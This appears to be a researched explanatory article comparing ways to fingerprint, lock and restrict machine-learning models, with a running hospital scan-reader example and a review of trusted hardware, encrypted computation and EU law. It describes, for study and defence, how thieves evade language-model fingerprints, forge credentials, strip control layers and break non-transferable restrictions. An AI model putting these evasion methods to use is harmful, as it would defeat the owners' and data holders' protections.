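Hu and colleagues' method did far worse when Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) tested it on 770 pairs of models in *Stemma*. Its AUC was 0.516, barely better than guessing. At a threshold that wrongly matched 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, it recognised only 7.1 per cent of related ones. Formatting probably explains some of the difference. For half of the original models, the group built fingerprints from plain text but sent them to many suspects inside a chat template, the extra text that marks the parts of a conversation. For the other half,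 they used chat templates for both steps, and the AUC for that half was still only 0.615.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin were promoting a rival method that uses ordinary multiple-choice questions. They pick 40 questions to which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. The method achieved an AUC of 0.967 and recognised 87.8 per cent of related pairs at the same 1 per cent rate of false matches. An independent comparison would be more convincing, but the result suggests that an owner may not need adversarial prompts.

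The trade-off between survival and uniqueness also appears in language models. In *SRAF*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built prompts for Llama-2-7B and tested them on Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of a Llama model. Prompts built on the original model alone worked on Vicuna 14 per cent of the time. Building them with a pruned version and a second chat template as well raised this to 56 per cent, but also raised the average false-positive rate on unrelated models from 0.3 to 3.5 per cent.

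Purification is a problem here too. When Wang, Xu and colleagues randomly deleted 5 per cent of the characters, their best prompts worked 26 per cent of the time, and at 10 per cent they never worked. A service that learned the prompts could also train its model to answer them differently. Hu and colleagues found that a thief who knew their prompts and token pairs could escape detection completely, so an owner who reveals fingerprints to prove one case may need new ones for the next case.

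### What a match is worth

Other recent tests also use ordinary questions. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from their unusual one-word answers to requests such as "Name a color", and found that 92 of 96 services matched the model they advertised. Of the other four, one had swapped its model, one was probably running the right model with different reasoning settings, and two remained unexplained. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses a similar approach and cites an earlier audit in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers inconsistent with the official weights. These tests suit a customer better than an owner's secret fingerprints do because they do not need white-box access to the model.

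A service may also change its model after passing a customer's test, or use the advertised model for only some requests. Suppose it sends one request in ten to a cheaper model that never gives the expected answer. The service will still match about 90 per cent of a set of fingerprints. Wang, Wang and colleagues' copy with 40 per cent of its weights pruned matched 89 per cent, so a threshold low enough to identify that copy would also pass this service. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for such partial swaps by counting unusual responses across many requests. It detected a 10 per cent swap at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9 per cent on 26 honest services.

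When copies of a model are rare, false matches can outnumber true ones. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 unrelated services and ten that use copies. At the error rates Zhang, Safronov and Martin report for their own method, the test would flag about ten of the unrelated services and nine of the copies. The researchers advise against basing an accusation on a score alone, and recommend checking it against licences and development records.

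A dishonest person could also use fingerprints to falsely claim someone else's model. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that methods that do not fix the expected answers in advance are vulnerable to such claims. For example, the person could choose adversarial examples that transfer well, so that an independent model also gives the "expected" answers. A judge could guard against this by running the same inputs on several unrelated models.

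Even a correct match only identifies a model and does not prevent its use. A licensed copy and a stolen one give the same answers, so the owner must still check who has permission to run it. Unlike a user credential, a fingerprint does not change what the model does for anyone, and a stolen copy keeps working until someone stops it through a contract, a court or the hosting company. A hospital that discovers a swapped model can stop sending scans but cannot take back those already sent.

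## Can such examples act as keys that unlock a model?

A company may want a stolen copy of its scan reader to be useless, not just recognisable. It can try to lock the model so that it gives good answers only when the input carries some sign of permission. Some designers train the network itself to need a special input. Others leave the network unchanged and add a separate check, which a thief who has the weights may be able to bypass.

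### A network that needs perturbed pictures

In Chen and Wu's scheme, the secret transform module turns a raw picture xᵣ into a processed picture xₚ, and the network learns to classify only the processed one correctly. Wu and Chen (2020), in *Anti-piracy Framework For Deep Neural Networks*, a patent application for the same scheme, give the training loss as

$$E = \alpha E_p + \beta E_r + \gamma \|x_p - x_r\|$$

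Eₚ is the cross-entropy loss on the processed picture, which is low when the network is confident in the right class. Eᵣ is the probability the network gives the right class for the raw picture, so training pushes it towards zero. The last term keeps the perturbation small. Wu and Chen set α and β to 1 and γ to 0.01.

Suppose a network gives the right class a probability of 0.9 for both versions of a picture. Eₚ is then −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and Eᵣ is 0.9, so they total about 1.005 before the size penalty. If training lowers the probability for the raw picture to 0.05, the total falls to about 0.155.

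They tried three kinds of module. The fixed module adds the same random pattern to every picture. Each pixel of the pattern has a 20 per cent chance of being +0.1 and a 20 per cent chance of being −0.1; otherwise it is zero. The learned module also uses one pattern for all pictures, but the pattern is learned in training. The generator is a small network that makes a different perturbation for each picture. The table gives accuracy on processed pictures, with accuracy on raw pictures in brackets. Fashion is a collection of small pictures of clothes.

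| Module | MNIST | Fashion | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary network) | 99.12% | 92.63% | 90.74% |
| Fixed | 99.24% (0.24%) | 91.65% (0.63%) | 89.73% (0.52%) |
| Learned | 99.18% (0.10%) | 92.56% (0.65%) | 90.58% (0.86%) |
| Generator | 99.23% (0.23%) | 92.55% (1.55%) | 90.61% (0.78%) |

Xue and colleagues quote the generator's figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10 as the results of the original 2018 paper. Authorised users lose at most about one percentage point of accuracy, and almost none with the generator.

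Random guessing would score 10 per cent on each of the three collections, so the network does far worse than chance on raw pictures. This may weaken the lock. Training rewards the network for giving the right class as little probability as possible, so the right class may often have the lowest score, and a thief who can see all the scores could pick that class. Wu and Chen also describe a loss that spreads the probability evenly over the classes. Accuracy on raw pictures would then be closer to 10 per cent, but a thief would learn less from the scores.

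### Guessing the perturbation

The figures in brackets are for the least capable of Chen and Wu's three pirates, who copies the network and feeds it ordinary pictures. Chen and Wu tested the other two pirates on the Fashion network.

| Module | Authorised user | Pirate who guesses a pattern: average (best) | Pirate who trains an imitation module: average (best) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 91.65% | 66.23% (78.96%) | Not tested |
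| Learned | 92.56% | 55.37% (79.42%) | Not tested |
| Generator | 92.55% | 3.17% (4.95%) | 77.24% (86.00%) |

The guessing pirate knows how large the changes are and how often they occur, but not the secret pattern. A random pattern of the same kind still unlocks much of the network's accuracy. Apparently, the network has learned to respond to that general kind of noise, and its accuracy depends little on the owner's specific pattern.

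Wu and Chen did not need to test imitation against the fixed and learned modules, because each adds the same pattern to every picture, and subtracting one raw picture from its processed version reveals it. The generator avoids this weakness, but a pirate who knows its design and has enough pairs of raw and processed pictures can train a good copy. The last column shows results for a pirate who has a pair for every training picture. With a tenth as many pairs, the best attempt still reached 82.11 per cent.

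Wu and Chen consider the scheme resistant because the best pirate remains more than five points behind an authorised user, and researchers often regard a gain of one point as significant. That standard is reasonable for comparing new classifiers, but a thief compares the stolen model with having no model. At 86 per cent, the thief has most of what the owner paid to develop. None of the three pirates retrains the stolen network on ordinary labelled pictures, though doing so might remove the need for a module.

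The scheme's main attraction is that only the small transform module needs protected hardware, while the large network can run on any computer. An owner who encrypted the weights instead would have to decrypt and run the whole network inside protected hardware, or compute on encrypted numbers, which is very slow. Wu and Chen suggest building the module into a camera that never releases the raw picture, so that nobody can collect pairs of raw and transformed pictures. The secret would then be about as safe as the camera's hardware, and anyone who borrowed the camera could use the model on whatever they photographed.

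### A picture as a login

Chen and Wu's scheme requires users to process every picture, whereas an ActiveGuard user submits one special picture and can then use the model normally. ActiveGuard relies on a classifier's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its top class. A well-trained classifier has very high confidence on almost all inputs, including most adversarial examples, so a picture with a top confidence of 0.30 is unlikely to occur by accident.

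Xue and colleagues use this as follows:

1. The owner chooses a few low confidences, such as 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40.
2. The owner gives each user a different combination of class and confidence. Ten classes and three confidences make 10 × 3 = 30 combinations, enough for 30 users.
3. For each user, the owner builds an adversarial example with the Carlini–Wagner attack, adding a term to the loss that penalises any departure from the chosen confidence. One user's credential might be a picture that the model classifies as "truck" with a confidence of 0.30.
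4. The user submits this picture. A control layer at the end of the model checks whether the top confidence is within 0.01 of one of the three permitted values.
5. If it is, the program reloads the model without the control layer. If not, the control layer returns a random class.

The tests used a small digit classifier, LeNet-5, on MNIST and a larger network on CIFAR-10. Authorised users got 99.15 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 91.46 per cent on CIFAR-10, while everyone else got 8.92 and 10 per cent. These figures provide little evidence about the use of adversarial examples. Authorised users are running the ordinary model and everyone else is getting random guesses among ten classes, so a password check with the same two outcomes would produce the same accuracies.

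The authentication tests are more informative. Xue and colleagues made 100 credentials for each of the 30 users. Between 96 and 100 per cent of each user's credentials worked on MNIST, and 99 or 100 per cent worked on CIFAR-10.

### How hard is a credential to forge?

To test forgery, Xue and colleagues submitted 10,000 unaltered test pictures, 10,000 adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method, and 10,000 made with the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack.

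| Forged credential | Accepted, MNIST | Accepted, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered picture | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.01% | 0.05% |

Xue and colleagues conclude that the scheme effectively resists forgery. But 0.01 per cent of 10,000 pictures is one picture, so at least one forgery succeeded in each of the six tests. A forger needs only one, because a credential can be reused. A random guess at a four-digit PIN has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a PIN is safe only if the system blocks people after a few wrong attempts.

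The forgers in this test also knew nothing about the scheme. Someone who knew the permitted confidences and had a similar model could aim for them. Such a forgery might not transfer precisely enough to the real model, but Xue and colleagues did not test this.

Adding users makes forgery easier. The permitted confidences can be as little as 0.02 apart, so the range from 0.10 to 0.50 has room for 20 of them. With ten classes, the maximum number of users is

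$$\frac{10 \times (0.50 - 0.10)}{2 \times 0.01} = 200$$

At that point the permitted values fill the whole range, so the control layer would accept almost any picture with a top confidence below 0.50, including an ordinary photograph that the model could not classify confidently. Because all ten classes are valid, the class would help identify which user has logged in but would not help keep anyone out.

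### What does the picture add to a password?

If a company runs its scan reader on its own server, outsiders cannot tamper with the control layer. But the same server could require a long random password, which would be much harder to guess than a confidence within 0.01 of a permitted value. Users can share either the picture or the password. With the picture, the model's own output can be used to identify the user, although the owner still needs a record of who received which combination.

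Neither check offers much protection if a thief has copied the model. The control layer is ordinary software that runs after the network has produced its answer, so anyone who holds the weights can remove it and use the network at full accuracy without a credential. Xue and colleagues list leaving the weights unchanged as an advantage of access control, because the owner does not have to retrain the network, but it also means that a stolen copy works without the control layer.

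ActiveGuard also has a separate watermark, which can only help to identify a stolen copy. The owner hides a 13-digit number in the weights of one layer and can later read it from a suspect copy. The number was still readable after 50 passes of fine-tuning.

The credentials may be less durable than the watermark. Each one has to produce a confidence within 0.01 of its target, so a routine update to the model could invalidate many of them at once, whereas a password would still work after any update. Xue and colleagues tested only the watermark against fine-tuning and pruning.

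### Locks trained into the weights

Ren, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away*, aim to build a lock that a thief could not easily remove. They first consider combining a good network, a bad network and a third network that detects a sign of permission and chooses between them. A thief with the weights could keep the good network and discard the rest, so their own scheme, M-LOCK, trains a single network to perform well with the sign of permission and badly without it.

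The sign of permission is a visible pattern, such as a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner. The owner stamps it on half of the training pictures and gives these their correct labels. The other half have no stamp and get wrong labels, which the owner chooses by one of three rules. An ordinary network scored 89.76 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 98.21 per cent on a collection of German traffic signs with more than 40 classes. The locked networks scored as follows:

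| Label for unstamped pictures | CIFAR-10, stamped | CIFAR-10, unstamped | Traffic signs, stamped | Traffic signs, unstamped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the same class | 89.47% | 10.20% | 86.31% | 6.34% |
| The next class on the list | 89.92% | 1.48% | 86.96% | 1.96% |
| A random class | 90.41% | 8.06% | 96.29% | 49.36% |

The rule with the lowest unstamped accuracy is probably the least secure. If the network has learned to answer "deer" for every cat and "dog" for every deer, a thief who notices can shift each answer back one class and recover most of the accuracy. Giving every unstamped picture the same label reveals much less, but on traffic signs it lowered accuracy for authorised users by about 12 percentage points.

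Random labels lowered accuracy on stamped pictures by only two points there, but the model still classified nearly half of the unstamped pictures correctly. This may be because random labels have no consistent pattern for the network to learn, so it applies what it learned from the stamped pictures to the unstamped ones.

M-LOCK rightly puts the lock in the model's weights, so a thief who copies the weights copies the lock too. But the key is easy to steal, because everyone uses the same visible stamp and a person who sees one authorised picture can copy the stamp onto any other. Ren and colleagues suggest hiding the stamp, or using a physical feature such as a custom scratch on the lens of a car's camera. Their main experiments measure accuracy with and without the stamp, but not how much fine-tuning it would take to remove the lock.

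Other designs use keys that are not part of the image. *Authority Backdoor* also trains the lock into the network, but the trigger can be a hardware fingerprint, a signal tied to one device. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (2021) uses a secret key to rearrange the network's internal values in blocks. *AdvParams* (2021) applies the idea of an adversarial perturbation to the model's weights. Changing a small number of them lowers accuracy by as much as 87.91 percentage points, and an authorised user can undo the changes. This protects the model only until the weights are restored, because a thief who copies them after that gets a working model.

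### Limiting a model to licensed data

All these locks control who can use a model, but an authorised user can still apply it to any data. A company might license its scan reader for one hospital's scans and want it to fail on everyone else's. In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) train models with this kind of restriction. The name resembles "non-transferable example", but it refers to a model's ability failing to carry over to other data.

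They call a body of similar data a domain. In the simplest version, the owner has examples from both the licensed domain and the one to block, and trains the model to minimise

$$L = L_S - \min(\beta,\ \alpha \cdot L_A \cdot L_{dis})$$

L_S is the loss on licensed data, L_A is the loss on blocked data, and L_dis measures how differently the network represents the two domains. Because of the minus sign, errors on blocked data and separation between the two domains lower the total loss. With α at 0.1, a blocked loss of 5 and a separation of 0.8 reduce the total by 0.4. The cap β, set at 1, stops this reduction from outweighing accuracy on licensed data.

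In one test, the licensed domain was MNIST-M, which places handwritten digits on varied backgrounds, and the blocked domain was plain MNIST. An ordinary network trained on MNIST-M scored 97.0 per cent on MNIST, while the restricted network scored 11.7 per cent. The restriction lowered accuracy on MNIST-M only from 91.3 to 89.2 per cent.

If the owner does not know which data to block, a generator makes altered versions of the licensed pictures to stand in for other domains. The owner can also add a faint patch to licensed pictures and train the model to be accurate only on patched pictures from the licensed domain. When that domain was MNIST, a model trained this way scored 98.5 per cent on patched MNIST pictures. It averaged 13.0 per cent across unpatched MNIST pictures and both patched and unpatched pictures from four other digit collections. The highest score on unlicensed data was 42.7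 per cent, by the model licensed for MNIST-M on patched MNIST pictures.

Copying the patch onto a different kind of picture therefore usually achieves little, unlike copying M-LOCK's stamp. But the patch is still the only barrier for pictures from the licensed domain, where the MNIST model scored 11.6 per cent without the patch. Wang and colleagues leave to future work whether someone could forge it.

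They also tried six ways of removing the restriction from a related version of the model, and none worked. But later attacks recovered up to about 72 percentage points of blocked accuracy in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile* (Hong, Shen and Liu, 2024), and up to 55.7 points without access to the weights in *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2025).

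The 55.7-point gain, from 9.0 to 64.7 per cent, came from attacking a successor to the original method. On the same task, the attack raised accuracy under the original method from 9.8 to 61.4 per cent. An unrestricted network scored 68.5 per cent on this task in the 2024 experiments, so the attack removed most of the restriction. The smallest gain was from 6.7 to 21.7 per cent, on a harder task where an unrestricted network scored only 34.0 per cent. For models that need a patch, the 2024 attack recovered at most 28.7 points of accuracy.

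Hong, Shen and Liu also proposed a defence against their own attack. On one pair of domains, it stopped the attack completely, and blocked accuracy stayed at 10.0 per cent. On another, the attack raised blocked accuracy from 7.0 to 23.6 per cent, compared with 31.2 per cent for the undefended model. They could not test the defence against the 2025 attack, which was not yet available.

In *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) then compared five methods under 15 attacks and found their robustness unsatisfactory. None of the 11 methods they list had been published with tests against both attackers with licensed data and attackers with labelled data from the blocked domain. The same research group took part in both attacks and in this comparison, so an independent test would be useful. Even so, a company could not rely on these methods to stop a determined customer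 from using its scan reader on another hospital's scans.

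## What would it take to use this as access control?

Suppose the hospital wants to send 10,000 recoded scans to the company. To recode them, it needs the insensitive directions of the company's model, which come from the first layer. That layer is a small part of most networks. In ViT-B it holds about 590,000 of 86 million weights, and in ResNet-50 about 9,400 of 25.6 million. The company could keep those weights private and send only the list of directions. The hospital also has to know how the model resizes and normalises pictures, or the pattern will not line up.

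Wang and colleagues consider this white-box access reasonable when a provider runs the model on its own servers, as with Google AutoML or AWS SageMaker. They also suggest that an authorised third party could recode the scans, so that end users never see the weights or the secret directions. But whoever recodes the scans sees the clean versions, so if the company does it, the hospital has already handed over the data it wanted to restrict.

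The subspace also has to stay secret, but the company always knows it and can use it to project the perturbation out. Recoding therefore cannot stop the company from reading the scans with another model. Recoding can only restrain outsiders and employees who have the files but not the weights. Wang and colleagues assume that outsiders could not estimate the subspace without the weights or a huge number of queries, but the covariance of many recoded scans may reveal it.

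Next, the company has to control who can run the model. If it sells its scan reader online, a thief with recoded scans could open an account and upload them. So even with recoding, the company needs an ordinary access list, with a login and a rule about which accounts may submit the hospital's files.

Finally, the numbers have to reach the first layer exactly as the hospital wrote them. Recompressing or resizing the files on the way could lower the authorised model's accuracy. The company can detect such changes with a checksum, a short number computed from the file that will almost certainly change if the file does.

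### When anyone can download the model

Neither the secrecy requirement nor the control requirement is met if the authorised model is public. Someone who has the recoded scans can download the model and run it on them. They can also read its first layer, compute the insensitive directions in a fraction of a second, and clean the scans for use with any other model. They don't need to know which model the hospital chose, because they can try popular ones until one gives sensible answers.

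Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on public models or versions fine-tuned from them. Anyone with the recoded street photograph that defeated GPT-5 could download InternVL3 and ask it what the picture shows. The demonstration is evidence that recoding is selective, but deploying it this way would not keep the photograph private.

A privately fine-tuned version of a public model may be no safer if its first layer has barely changed. Before relying on recoding, the hospital should ask the company which public model it started from and test whether that model can read the recoded scans.

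### Several clients

A hospital with ten clients can recode its scans separately for each one. This needs little computation, since 100,000 recodings take about 11 seconds. Storage is a bigger constraint. If the hospital releases 224-by-224-pixel pictures as four-byte numbers, each client's set takes up about 6 gigabytes, or about 60 for all ten.

Separate recodings let the owner stop supplying one client without affecting the others, but they do not protect clients from one another's mistakes. If one client cleans its scans and someone steals the cleaned copies, the thief has readable pictures and no longer needs the other nine versions. The thief could also pair those pictures with another client's recoded files to learn that client's subspace.

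The alternative is one shared recoding that every authorised model can read. Wang and colleagues point out that all the models must be insensitive to the directions it uses, so the usable subspace can shrink as the group grows. They leave the details to future work, but if each model's first layer has n inputs and m outputs, each additional unrelated model can remove up to m null directions.

| Models sharing one recoding | Null directions left, ViT-base with 32-pixel patches | Null directions left, one ResNet-50 window |
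| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,304 | 83 |
| 2 | 1,536 | 19 |
| 3 | 768 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The layer sizes guarantee these numbers. Models with a common ancestor may share more directions, and the owner can add directions that are only nearly null, with some loss of accuracy. A smaller subspace is also easier for an outsider to learn, because finding all its directions takes fewer samples.

### Revocation and updates

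The hospital cannot revoke a recoded scan after releasing it. If the contract ends, the hospital can stop sending new scans, but the company still has the old ones and the model that reads them. Ordinary encryption has the same weakness once the recipient has decrypted a file.

An update can also lock out a company that still has permission. Because the perturbation is so much stronger than the picture, even slightly retraining the first layer could make the company's archive of recoded scans useless. A new image size or normalisation rule could do the same even if no weights change.

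The company could freeze the first layer and update only the later ones. This keeps old files readable, but anyone who has learned the subspace can keep using it. If the company doesn't freeze the first layer, the hospital has to keep its clean scans and recode them each time that layer changes.

### Silent failures and unreadable files

A classifier that receives scans recoded for another model will still return a diagnosis for each one, and the output may give no sign that the input was noise. This could happen without an attack, for example if the company's main server failed and a backup ran last year's model. Decryption software can be set up to report an error when it has the wrong key, but Wang and colleagues warn that their method can fail silently.

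The hospital could add 20 recoded scans with known diagnoses to each batch. With five equally common diagnoses, a model that is right 92 per cent of the time should get about 18 right, and one that is guessing should get about four. The company would hold back the results for the whole batch if the score was too low. This check would catch a wrong model, but not damage to a few files.

People cannot check the files either. A technician who opens a recoded scan cannot tell whether it shows the right patient, or even a chest, so human review depends on the hospital's clean copies. Wang and colleagues intend the files to be unreadable, because a picture that people can read would also be useful to other models.

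Regulators may need those copies too. Notified bodies are independent organisations that check whether products meet EU rules. In *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects its members to need access to manufacturers' data sets and, if necessary, to independent data for extra tests. An assessor who received only recoded scans could run the authorised model on them, but could not check the diagnoses against the pictures or compare the model with another.

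### Why not send an encrypted file?

Standard encryption is the better choice against a thief who has only the transmitted file. The hospital could encrypt its ordinary scans and send the company the key. Anyone who intercepted the files would be unable to read them without the key, and the company would recover every pixel exactly. The hospital would not need the model's first layer, and the company could update its model freely.

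Recoding could still help after the company decrypts the file. Wang and colleagues argue that online services often copy, cache and reuse uploaded data beyond its original purpose. If the scans were recoded before encryption, a decrypted copy left on a backup disk would be hard for most models to read. An employee who fed the scans to an unauthorised model would get useless answers.

The hospital would therefore gain a second barrier against accidents and casual misuse inside the company. This barrier would not stop a company that decides to break its contract, because the company has the model's weights. The hospital would have to decide whether the benefit justifies the risk of unreadable archives and silent failures.

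A simpler arrangement is for the company to let the hospital run the whole model on the hospital's own computers, so the scans never have to leave. Some companies will refuse because they fear a customer could copy the model, though trusted hardware may help prevent this.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. It can also provide attestation, a signed measurement of the software it has loaded. The hospital would use these features as follows:

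1. The company loads its scan reader into the protected environment.
2. The hardware signs a measurement of the program and its weights.
3. The hospital compares this with the measurement of the version it approved, and sends the decryption key only if they match.
4. The program decrypts the scans inside the environment and releases only the diagnoses.

This ties the data to one model more strictly than recoding does, since changing a single weight changes the measurement. It also lets the hospital revoke access by refusing to send the key for the next session. The hospital has to check that the approved program cannot export the scans or save the key, and it has to trust the hardware's maker.

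The slowdown from confidential computing is now often modest. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8 per cent loss of throughput for language models on Nvidia's H100 chips, with smaller losses for larger batches and inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a larger effect on waiting times, which rose by about 21 per cent for one language model and 27 to 30 per cent for another.

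*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that throughput on the newer B200 chip falls by 1 to 3 per cent with careful configuration and by 30 to 40 per cent with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with an interest in the technology, but they report the poor results as well as the good ones. None of these figures comes from a scan reader, so the hospital would need to run its own test.

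### Computing on encrypted scans

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer work on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The hospital would send encrypted scans, the company would run its model on them, and the hospital would decrypt the diagnoses. Unlike recoding, this would prevent the company from reusing the data with another model, because the company would never see a scan or a result.

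FHE is far slower than ordinary computation. Wang and colleagues tried it at the scale of their own experiments and gave up when one image took more than 30 minutes. *WHET* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites times of 301 to 1,447 seconds for image networks on a single-threaded processor, with the slowest more than 30,000 times slower than unencrypted computation. The specialised chip it proposes would cut these times to between 33.1 and 239 milliseconds, but hospitals cannot base their plans on a chip that is still a proposal.

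Results on existing hardware have also improved. In *NPUFHE*, Changke, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran ResNet-20, a small image network, on one encrypted CIFAR-10 picture in 9.87 seconds using an AI accelerator, compared with 810.70 seconds on an ordinary processor. Accuracy was 92.21 per cent with encryption and 92.41 per cent without. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) averaged 8.86 seconds per picture with the same kind of network by processing 512 pictures together, so the whole batch took about 76 minutes.

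At 9.87 seconds each, 10,000 pictures would take about 27 hours with FHE, compared with just over one second for recoding. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide and ResNet-20 is much smaller than ResNet-50, so full-sized scans would take far longer. FHE may suit a hospital that sends a few scans a day and can wait for the answers, but not one that needs thousands of results quickly.

Another option is to divide the work, as *PRICE* (2026) does by processing each picture partly on a nearby device and partly, in encrypted form, in the cloud. Accuracy was identical with and without encryption on five data sets, including one with 1,000 classes. A hospital that used this design would probably have to run part of the company's model itself.

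### The comparison in *Catch-Only-One*

Wang and colleagues compared recoding with FHE and two other methods. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that a finished model reveals little about any one person in its training data. ALGOSPEC, which several of the same researchers published in 2024, replaces parts of a computation with polynomials so that data work only with a chosen type of algorithm. The first version of the paper gives these accuracies for authorised use:

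| Method | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | ViT-B, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 98.2% | 80.3% | 98.8% | 81.6% |
| Differential privacy | 59.8% | 63.1% | – | – |
| FHE | 87.8% | – | – | – |
| ALGOSPEC | 6.4% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Recoding | 97.7% | 80.2% | 98.7% | 81.3% |

Recoding scores much better than the other methods in the table, but the revised paper describes them as "not like-for-like baselines". The methods solve different problems. Differential privacy protects people in the training data and does not control who can run a model on released pictures. FHE hides the input from whoever runs the model. ALGOSPEC works with simple classifiers such as naive Bayes, but its errors build up in deep networks, so its scores here mainly reflect how poorly suited it is to them.

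The FHE figure is also misleading beside the others in its column. It comes from an earlier paper on ResNet-20, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that encryption preserved that network's accuracy. The gap between 98.2 and 87.8 per cent therefore comes from the difference in networks, not from encryption. The table also omits trusted hardware, the option closest to what the hospital wants.

### Purpose and permission in European law

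Wang and colleagues present recoding as a way to enforce purpose limitation, a rule in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Organisations must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and the data must be "not further processed in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". The article makes special provision for research, statistics and archiving in the public interest.

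The rule restricts what the scans may be used for, but recoding only restricts which models can read them. The company could use the authorised scan reader to help an insurer set prices, which might well break the rule even though the model is approved. It could also switch to a better scan reader for the same diagnoses, which might be lawful but would not work on the recoded scans. The mismatch is worse for a general model such as InternVL3, because it will answer almost any question about a picture.

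Article 6(4)(e) of the GDPR, included in privacy-regulation.eu's *Dossier for "Encryption"*, lists encryption and pseudonymisation among the safeguards that count when an organisation judges whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. Recoding is not cryptographic encryption, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so a hospital should not assume it would count as encryption. It might still count as an additional safeguard, but the hospital would need legal advice on that.

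The paper's legal argument for white-box access is weaker. Wang and colleagues cite point 4.5 of Annex VII to the EU AI Act, which gives notified bodies access to a high-risk system's trained model and its parameters. According to *Annex VII* on the European Commission's website, a notified body gets this access only if it needs it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, has exhausted all other reasonable means, and makes a reasoned request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply. The point doesn't give customers access to the weights or let a notified body use them to recode a customer's data.

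Changes to the law in 2026 do not fill this gap. The amending regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps point 4.5 for AI in certain regulated products, a group that included medical devices in the original Act. It also requires companies that supply parts of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the technical access its provider needs to comply with the Act, but a hospital that only sends scans to the system is not the provider. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) requires developers of general-purpose models to give the Commission access for its evaluations, which again helps a regulator and not a data owner.

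Wang and colleagues also rely on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The court explained in its press release that the customer must receive an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision. Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) concludes that disclosing the algorithm is neither necessary nor helpful for this. The right also belongs to the person affected, so a patient might use it, but it would not give the hospital access to a weight matrix.

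Their remaining example is US supervisory guidance that expected banks to validate their own use of vendor products. A bank can often do that by testing a product's answers, without reading its weights. In practice, the hospital would have to get access to the first layer through its contract, which should also settle who may run the model, how much notice the company must give before an update, and what happens to the scans when the contract ends.

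Recoding may also restrict people who have signed no contract. Wang and colleagues warn about opaque restrictions, which could be a problem for public data sets. If a health agency publicly released scans that only one company's model could read, other researchers might assume the files were damaged and never learn that someone had decided to exclude them. A written licence at least states its terms. An agency that used recoding could label the files, name the authorised model and explain how to apply for clean copies. Naming the model would reveal little as long as its weights were private.
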